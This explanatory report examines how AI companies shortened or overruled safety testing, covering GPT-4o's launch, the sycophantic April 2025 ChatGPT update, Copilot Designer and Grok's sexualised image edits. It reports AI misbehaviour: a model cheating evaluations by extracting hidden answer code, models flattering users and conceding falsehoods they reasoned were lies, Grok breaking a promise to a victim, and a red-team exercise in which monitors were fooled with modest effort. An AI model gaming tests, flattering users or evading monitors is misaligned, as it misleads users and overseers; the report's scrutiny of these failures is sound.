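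Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, that Altman moved up the launch to beat Google, and that the company then compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

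The Post had published the one-week figure more than a year earlier, and Fortune had already reported the Google motive, so the complaint adds little evidence for either. Neither article included the original date the complaint alleges, or its claim that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. Fortune's source said Murati refused the extra time. Both executives might have done so, and internal emails from the spring of 2024 would be the obvious place to check. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT.

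Even if every allegation about the schedule is true, that would not show that the short tests contributed to the death. The tests in the Post's report concerned catastrophic risks such as bioweapons, and another month of them would probably not have revealed how GPT-4o talked to a suicidal teenager over a long period. OpenAI also kept updating the model after launch (it withdrew one update in April 2025 for being too flattering), so the version Adam used may have behaved differently from the one staff tested in May 2024.

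Other parts of OpenAI's testing were more relevant to the harm in the Raine case. External red teamers looked at content about self-harm. During early testing, OpenAI also noticed people using language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It said these instances seemed benign and that it would study emotional reliance over longer periods. OpenAI therefore recognised this uncertainty about the product, but its description does not show that anyone asked it to delay the launch as a result.

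### Leike's resignation and the release of o1

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned within days of GPT-4o's launch. The team studied how to keep future, far more capable AI systems from endangering humanity. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

Leike's criticism is more valuable than another anonymous complaint because he was a senior insider and put his name to it. However, his statement does not mention GPT-4o's tests, and he ran a different team from the one that carried them out. He later joined Anthropic, a competitor, but his criticism matched what the Post's sources inside the company said.

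William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. According to the Sun Journal, he left in February 2024, so he was describing earlier products and did not witness what happened in May. His remark suggests that GPT-4o was not the first launch to put safety staff under this kind of pressure.

OpenAI also hurried the release of o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, which it unveiled on 12 September 2024. Kahn and colleagues reported that some employees considered o1 too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. Altman pushed for a quick launch anyway, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Many of the teams under Murati objected and, according to one source, their objections "were overruled". The team that normally makes a model safer and more helpful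 before its release was still working on o1 after the launch.

This account comes closer to an overruled warning than anything in the reports about GPT-4o. But it doesn't specify what the employees thought o1 might do, and much of their complaint seems to have been that nobody had turned it into a proper product. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of the board's safety committee, replied that the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations" and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely. OpenAI had released only a preview of o1 and a smaller version.

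The competitive pressure on o1 was also different. OpenAI was trying to raise up to $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, and a model that looked better than its competitors' would help. Fortune did not report that a rival's launch event determined o1's release date.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Eight people familiar with the process said the tests had become less thorough, with too little time and money for finding and reducing risks. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. People familiar with the matter blamed "competitive pressures". One person testing o3 called the haste "reckless" because the technology had become more dangerous.

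OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation would explain some of the reduction in testing time, because a program can grade thousands of answers overnight, but it would not explain why outside testers also got so little time, unless they had automated their work too.

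The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models for misuse, but had done so only in a limited way and on an older model. OpenAI did make the special biology version of GPT-4o. But when it released o3-mini in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, its safety report mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o and gave no such results for the newer model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the public deserved to know if the company was not following through. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning and that its reports were open about its methods. But its framework had promised tests on fine-tuned versions, so omitting them for a new model looks more like bypassing a review than shortening it.

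Former staff also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested a "checkpoint", an unfinished version of a model, and then released a later version. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the final models.

Outside evaluators have since published more about their own access, including METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the newsletter author miclchen, collects such statements from companies and evaluators. Miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked it, so entries supported only by the list are less certain than those from the evaluators' own pages.

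| Model and release | Who tested | Reported time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Testers in general | Six months | Unnamed people, in Goldbach |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's safety staff | One week or nine days | Sun Journal; Kahn and colleagues |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | Six days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Seven days | miclchen |
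| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week | miclchen |
| o3, April 2025 | Some testers | Less than a week | Unnamed people, in Goldbach |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days | miclchen |
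| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI, testing its safeguards | "Multiple weeks" | OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. A week of testing for several dangers by a company's whole safety team is different from a week of testing for one danger by a small nonprofit. The figure for GPT-4 comes from unnamed people, though it fits OpenAI's statement that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the release. Companies also disclose testing periods selectively, so models missing from the table may have had more or less time.

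With those reservations, the drop in testing time after GPT-4 is large. It did not decline steadily after that, since METR had three times as long to test GPT-5 as GPT-4.5. The problem extends beyond OpenAI, as the shortest period in the table is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to formally assess that model because it would have needed a significant amount of time to develop the experiments.

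The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the largest risks. Of the specialist evaluators in the table, only METR came near this, with access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

The evaluator METR wrote that it had tested o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time" and only with simple software around the models. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's*. Hurried tests usually underestimate a model's dangerous abilities, because testers may not have time to find the prompts that reveal them.

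METR's effective testing time for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also shorter than two weeks. It received a first version of the model on 4 November 2025 and a second on the 7th. On the 12th, it learned that a bug might have affected the second version and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a draft of its report on the 14th. Unless otherwise noted, the published report uses results from after the bug notice.

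### Evaluators inside the companies

More testing days would not have solved METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, which is far beyond what the test could reliably measure. METR considered neither estimate reliable and relied partly on other scores and information from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond its rivals.

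METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving inside the company and that OpenAI had shared those incidents. But METR worried that a later model might seem to behave well only because it had learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that checking this would require deep access to a company's internal systems. An evaluator does not get that access from a few weeks with a finished model.

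METR also lacked full control over what it could publish, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said the reviews had not led it to change any conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluations as formal oversight. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for such work, but METR depends on the companies for access to unreleased models.

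In a pilot exercise in early 2026, METR assessed the risks from several companies' internal use of AI, and one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for some weeks. METR (2026) reported that the researcher, playing a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the existing monitors "with modest effort". An outsider with access only to the finished product could not have run this test. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

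The companies still had considerable influence over the pilot's results. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and it called for clearer standards on what they must disclose. One commenter on the report noted that, according to a footnote, a company could have left the pilot at any time without anyone announcing it.

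In the autumn of 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI made longer-term arrangements with outside evaluators. In October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's programme, announced in November, covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

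If such evaluators had been at OpenAI in May 2024, they might have seen that the tests were unfinished, and they could have said so without fearing for their jobs. But the terms on delaying publication would have mattered. Testing began only nine days before the launch, so even a two-week delay would have kept their findings from the public until GPT-4o was already in use.

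## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: user ratings against testers' doubts

A year after GPT-4o's hurried release, OpenAI shipped an update to the model and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. According to OpenAI, the update had done well in automated tests and users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers had doubts, and managers had to decide which evidence to trust. OpenAI did not blame a shortage of testing time.

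### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT praised almost anything. One user jokingly proposed opening a café that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. This account comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reports that when a user wrote that he was going to stop taking his medication, ChatGPT answered "I am so proud of you".

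Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Altman announced on Tuesday that free users were back on the old version and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day, Fortune reported. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode.

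The behaviour broke OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which said that the assistant exists to help users, not flatter them. In a longer explanation published on 2 May, OpenAI also treated sycophancy as a safety problem, because the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

### How approval turns into flattery

The scores used in a model's second round of training combine several reward signals, each a number meant to measure one quality, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

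The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also click thumbs-up when an answer makes them feel good, and those clicks look the same in the data as clicks for a helpful answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training uses only two scores between 0 and 1. The first, q, measures the quality of an answer, and the second, u, predicts whether the user will like it. If w is the weight on quality, the total reward is

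w × q + (1 − w) × u.

For the cereal café, a frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a gushing answer scores 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight on quality | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the gushing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

An engineer who lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.6 sees no problem, because training still favours the frank answer. If a second change lowers it to 0.4, training starts to favour flattery. This switch happens at different weights for different requests, so in practice the flattery would spread gradually.

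OpenAI's early assessment is similar. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that staff traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

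Researchers already knew about this risk. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed one of Anthropic's datasets on which answers people preferred, and found that matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of the preferred answer. The effect was modest, as any single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by at most about 6 percent. A model trained to predict these preferences also favoured truthful answers.

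Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that training on preferences is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models' scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterward. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models learned from prepared pairs of answers instead of live user ratings, so the result doesn't rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause. It is compatible with OpenAI's explanation that the update released a tendency the model already had.

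The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he claimed were the update's hidden instructions, which told the model to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI does not list the prompt among the causes, although its first fix was to change the prompt.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The automated tests covered personality as well as skills, but not broadly or deeply enough to catch the flattery. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance and how chatbots mirror users, but the release checks did not yet include their work. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so OpenAI could have had one before the April 2025 update.

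The A/B test failed for a different reason. The ratings it compared included thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI had just rewarded the model for getting during training. A more flattering model and a more helpful one would both do well on such a test, so OpenAI could not tell from a good result which it had built. That made the result almost no help in judging the testers' doubts, yet OpenAI treated it as a reason to set them aside.

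Trial users may have liked the update because warmth is pleasant in a single answer and becomes grating only when it is repeated in every reply. The public was mocking the same version within a weekend. OpenAI's first statement supports this reading, since the company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

The flattery was common enough for a simple test to find. Serious harm from it would be much rarer, and an A/B test of ordinary size could miss that harm even if someone were looking for it. If an update seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial on 50,000 people would harm about five of them, while a release to 500 million would harm about 50,000.

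Five extra cases are hard to notice because some people have a crisis whichever version they use. Suppose that 7 in every 10,000 show signs of one anyway. In two groups of 50,000, the company would expect 35 cases with the old version and 40 with the new. Chance alone typically makes two such counts differ by about nine, so a gap of five could easily be due to chance. With 600,000 people in each group, the expected counts would be 420 and 480. That gap of 60 is twice the typical chance difference of 30, so a careful analyst would have reason to suspect the new version.

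After August 2025, OpenAI's safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 7 in 10,000 users, equivalent to 560,000 people. The figure does not show whether ChatGPT had harmed any of them.

To count cases of psychological distress, OpenAI would also have had to look for them. In the spring of 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for distress. Such a case could even have looked like a success in the figures the company did collect, because someone who believes that a chatbot is revealing the secrets of the universe may approve of its answers and come back every day.

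More sophisticated tests may not solve this problem. In simulations from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), models trained on user feedback learned to win approval through manipulation, but their scores on existing sycophancy tests often did not rise much.

### What the testers said

OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Some expert testers worried more about a change in tone and style, and some felt the model was slightly off. The company considered whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because trial users had liked it, and now calls that decision wrong.

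Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the doubts came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said the version, known internally as HH, felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody had flagged it. Both could be literally true if the testers used the word on Slack but wrote something vaguer in their formal feedback. The Slack messages would show what the testers wrote there and whether anyone with authority over the launch read it.

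In OpenAI's account, testers felt that the model was slightly off, so the managers overruled a doubt too vague to count as a warning about harm. Employees describe a more specific complaint, that the chatbot validated people too much, which the company's own rules prohibited. If the employees are right and that complaint reached the managers, the managers overruled a warning.

OpenAI wrote that trial users liked the update. Four employees gave engagement a larger role, telling the Times that users were also more likely to return to HH daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had brought in a company in early 2023 to measure usage, a decision he described as controversial at the time. Two years later, the return rate had become an important measure.

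OpenAI defends this measure by arguing that people come back to a product because it is useful. But in the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not prove that heavy use harmed them, since troubled people may turn to a chatbot more often, but it does show that high usage can be a bad sign.

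Some staff had objected to the training method before HH. Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, and that ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day. People who worked on the model said engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates "despite earlier warnings from some staffers" that overusing them could make the model unsafe. This is closer to a safety warning than the testers' comments about tone were. But the article does not identify the staff or the person they told, so it's unclear whether a decision-maker rejected their advice.

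In March 2025, Altman and other leaders also received puzzling emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails show that OpenAI's leaders had heard about the new behaviour a month before the update, though the senders were enthusiastic users rather than testers raising a concern.

The managers had a reasonable argument for launching. Expert testers can dislike a change that most people would welcome, and a company that stopped whenever a tester felt uneasy would seldom release anything. But the managers could have delayed the launch while they asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong and checked how often it happened. Giving the model a few hundred bad business ideas and counting how often it praised them would have been an adequate test.

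### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability and similar problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "qualitative signals" even when an A/B test looks good, so testers' impressions can now stop a release in principle. Somebody else still decides whether those impressions are serious enough. The two newspaper investigations, both published more than six months later, describe no launch that was stopped because of testers' impressions.

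The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, explain even small updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It told the Journal that it had adjusted training so that user feedback would not have too much influence.

OpenAI rolled the update back to a version that it said had "more balanced" behaviour. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

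The Times found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, in which nine people were hospitalized and three died. HH, the April update, was in general use for only a few days before OpenAI returned to GG, so it cannot account for months of troubling conversations. The lawsuits over GPT-4o also concern more than this one release. OpenAI maintains that it is uncertain how far a chatbot causes such crises.

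### Sycophancy in later models

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered people less. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the share of sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for subscribers.

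Many users disliked the change and found GPT-5 cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI took some people's preference for the older model's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to Fortune (2026). A chatbot can be warm and still disagree with people, but customers who miss a model they saw as a friend may not separate warmth from agreement when they rate a chatbot's answers.

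Chatbots still struggle in long conversations. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user who never gives up a mistaken belief and makes a new argument every turn. They gave each chatbot 100 questions that contained a false claim and 100 that contained a stereotype. A chatbot failed if it stated the mistaken belief as true in its own voice or if it did not know the right answer at the start. The second kind of failure happened in 2 to 8 percent of the false-claim questions.

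| Model | False claims: failures within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: failures within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave way on stereotypes in a fifth of the conversations, but never in the first five turns, so a five-turn test would have given it a perfect score. Ignorance does not explain most of these failures. In one conversation, DeepSeek's model eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, after its written reasoning had described agreeing as a lie.

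Few real users argue for 25 turns, so these rates exaggerate the everyday problem. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 real conversations and found sycophancy in 9 percent of them. The rate was 25 percent for relationship advice and 38 percent for spirituality. It was twice as high when users pushed back as when they didn't. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems, and its sycophancy rate on relationship advice in a stress test was half that of the previous model. Anthropic used Claude to grade the conversations and acknowledges that it cannot prove the new training caused the improvement.

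Comparisons between companies need particular care. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that the position of a formatting instruction in one widely used test changed how often models gave in. Such details can change which model looks worse. In Tang and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. The rise between 5 and 25 turns is more reliable than the ranking, because it appears in every commercial model they tested.

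### Whether competition played a part

Neither newspaper reports that OpenAI chose the date of the April update because of a rival's launch. It was one of five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and OpenAI had not publicly promised a date. Waiting another week would have done the company little harm. The launch therefore looks like an ordinary product decision in which managers trusted user figures over their colleagues' judgement.

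Competition had more influence on what OpenAI was trying to maximise. The Journal reported that the company paid close attention to LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks rival companies' models by having people compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. An anonymous early version of GPT-4o had done far better there than expected, though it showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. This success encouraged engineers to keep training on user preferences. Like the thumbs-up button, the leaderboard rewarded answers that users liked.

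A company without rivals might have made the same choice. OpenAI needed billions of dollars from investors and had to justify its valuation, and growth in daily users helped with both.

Later evidence connects competition with user approval more directly. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In his "code red" memo in December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and gave the top of LM Arena as an example of where OpenAI should be. The Journal reported that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. A spokeswoman said OpenAI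 balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT could become warmer without becoming too agreeable.

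## Image generators and warnings about sexual and violent pictures

OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, kept offering their image generators for months before acting on complaints that the tools produced sexual or violent pictures. The main witness against Microsoft is a named engineer whose letters are public. The evidence about xAI is weaker, although the harm was much greater, because most of the employees who described warnings about its chatbot, Grok, spoke anonymously.

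### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Microsoft introduced its image generator as Bing Image Creator in March 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024), and later renamed it Copilot Designer. By the end of that year the tool ran on DALL-E 3, which OpenAI had released in October. Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft who did not work on the product, tested it in his spare time. In early December he found what he described as a security vulnerability that let him bypass some of the model's guardrails. He reported it to Microsoft and then, at Microsoft's direction, to OpenAI.

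Jones soon decided that the problem went beyond one vulnerability. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, Jones (2024) wrote that the tool sometimes added sexualised women to pictures when the request was not sexual. It also produced photorealistic images of teenagers with assault rifles and disturbing pictures about abortion. He attached his earlier letters and sent the committee more than 200 examples.

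Someone has to want a harmful picture to exploit the vulnerability, but a child doing homework could get a sexualised image without asking for one. Because the request is harmless, only a filter that checks the finished picture can catch it. Jones's 200 examples show that such pictures got through, but not how often, since he was looking for failures and his letter doesn't give the total number of pictures he generated.

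Before Jones described this fault, OpenAI had acknowledged in its DALL-E 3 system card, published on 3 October 2023, that harmless requests to an early version could "occasionally" lead to suggestive pictures, especially of women. The card does not show that the released model did this as often, but Jones's examples show that the problem remained.

Jones's own warning came two months after DALL-E 3's release and about nine months after Microsoft's tool appeared. He was therefore asking Microsoft to withdraw a product from sale, which is harder to agree to than a delay because it means publicly admitting a fault.

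### Microsoft's response to Jones

On 14 December 2023 Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. He told Microsoft about it, and his manager soon replied that the legal department demanded he delete the post and would email him the reasons. He deleted it. By his account the email never came, and the legal department would not talk to him.

In late January 2024, the news site 404 Media reported on sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift. The images allegedly came from a group that shared ways around the safeguards on tools such as Microsoft's. Jones wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general that this was the kind of abuse he had feared. The episode illustrates the danger, though there is no evidence that the group used the vulnerability he had found. Microsoft added safeguards against pornographic deepfakes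 around this time, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content*.

Jones also published an internal post that received more than 70,000 views, and met senior managers responsible for Copilot Designer. When Microsoft would not withdraw the tool, he suggested adding warnings and changing the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". He says Microsoft did neither. A new rating would have told parents about the risk without any engineering work, though it would not have fixed the tool. Meanwhile, Microsoft was advertising Copilot during the Super Bowl as a product for "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device."

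Some of Jones's reports may have had no effect because of how Microsoft handled them. The company's Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that forwarded them to five employees, and it issued no tracking numbers. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told Jones that the office did not pass reports about the product on to the product's managers. Josh McDuffie, an artist outside the company, said he had spent weeks telling Microsoft about a way around the safeguards and had received no answer, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024).

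On 6 March 2024, after three months of using Microsoft's internal reporting channels, Jones wrote to the board committee and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. The agency confirmed receiving his letter but did not comment further. In its reply, Microsoft thanked Jones for his testing and said it had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels" (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*).

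By 8 March, Microsoft had blocked several phrases that led to the offending pictures, and the tool rejected requests for pictures of children with assault rifles. The company said it was "putting additional controls in place" to strengthen its filters, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Is Blocking Terms That Cause Its AI To Go Rogue*. The tool could still produce violent crash scenes and copyrighted Disney characters. Blocking a phrase is a crude fix because it also stops harmless requests that contain it and may not prevent the same picture if the request is reworded.

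If Jones's account is accurate, the managers in charge of the product heard a specific warning and overruled it by keeping the tool on sale without fixing the problem. Microsoft partly fixed it after the dispute became public. The account depends mostly on one man, but he wrote it down at the time and under his own name. The speed of the March changes suggests that Microsoft could have made some of them in December.

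### Grok and the photographs on X

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and promoted its chatbot, Grok, as edgier than other chatbots. In December 2025 the company built Grok's image-editing tools into X, Musk's social network. Anyone with an account could have Grok alter a photograph, including one that someone else had posted, and Grok would post the result publicly. Within weeks, people were using it on a huge scale to edit photos of women, without their consent, to show them in underwear or bikinis. Some did the same with photos of children.

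Other companies' generators have also produced sexualised images of apparent minors. But X supplied the photographs, the editing tool and the audience in one place, and victims could easily come across the results.

Three counts give an idea of the scale. They come from Gold's CNN report *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* (early January 2026), *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, and Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (February 2026).

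| Who counted | Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a European nonprofit | 25 December to 1 January | 53% of sampled pictures of people showed minimal clothing; 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger | Gold |
| An analysis that Bloomberg reported | 24 hours in late December | Up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour | *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images, of which 23,000 appeared to show children | Siddiqui and colleagues |

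The 3 million images average about 11,400 an hour, well above Bloomberg's figure. The trend may have grown in January, or the two groups may have defined "sexualised" differently. Most of the pictures were probably not nudes, since Grok typically blocked requests for them.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls the 23,000 pictures child sexual abuse material. That figure is an estimate of how many sexualised pictures appeared to show children, and whether any one of them is illegal depends on the picture and the country. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, Grok would have made more than 200 such pictures a day.

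### What employees had warned about

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, possibly in breach of the law. The concern was specific and matched what later happened. The Information had also reported in November 2025, a month before xAI added the editing tools to X, that staff there worried Grok's image generator could spread illegal pictures.

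It is less certain that these warnings reached anyone who could change Grok. X's safety teams had little or no oversight of what Grok posted, and two people said the teams struggled to find out which part of xAI to contact. One of Gold's sources said staff had consistently raised concerns with Musk himself about inappropriate content in general, but neither report describes a warning to him about undressing people in photographs. If the specific warnings stopped with managers at X who had no power over Grok, nobody strictly overruled them, and the fault lay in an organisation that gave its safety staff no way to reach someone who could act.

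But xAI had other ways of knowing. A person who worked with the image generator said requests to undress people had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 percent of them. In June, a post on X about the practice got more than 27 million views. Musk clearly knew of the trend by the first days of January 2026, because he was reposting pictures of himself and others in bikinis. Whatever he had heard before then, he left the feature running for some time afterward.

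xAI had also loosened its rules. It originally told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025, two people said, that had changed, and someone on the image generator heard that it was fine to label AI-made nudes. One of Gold's sources said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring". He complained about restrictions on the image generator at a staff meeting shortly before the scandal.

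Around the time of that meeting, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced they were leaving. Neither report gives their reasons. Critics often point out that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while rivals had dozens. That team dealt with dangers such as cyberweapons, so its size shows how little xAI invested in safety generally, but not how many people worked on sexual images.

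### xAI's answer and the restrictions

When an X user complained on 1 January, an xAI employee replied that the team was looking into tightening the guardrails. Two days later Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The company sent an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies," to CNN's questions.

Grok posted an apology for "lapses in safeguards", but that is not an admission by the company, because a chatbot writes a plausible answer to whatever a user asks and executives may not have approved it. Such statements are also unreliable. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk and is in a custody dispute with him, said Grok confirmed that she did not consent and promised to stop making images of her, then made more explicit ones. She sued in January 2026, according to PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny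 after generating sexual deepfake images*.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok," which may be true but doesn't address a complaint about pictures of children in underwear. He also blamed unexpected results on users who hacked the chatbot with hostile requests. That explanation doesn't fit the evidence that ordinary users got these pictures by asking for them.

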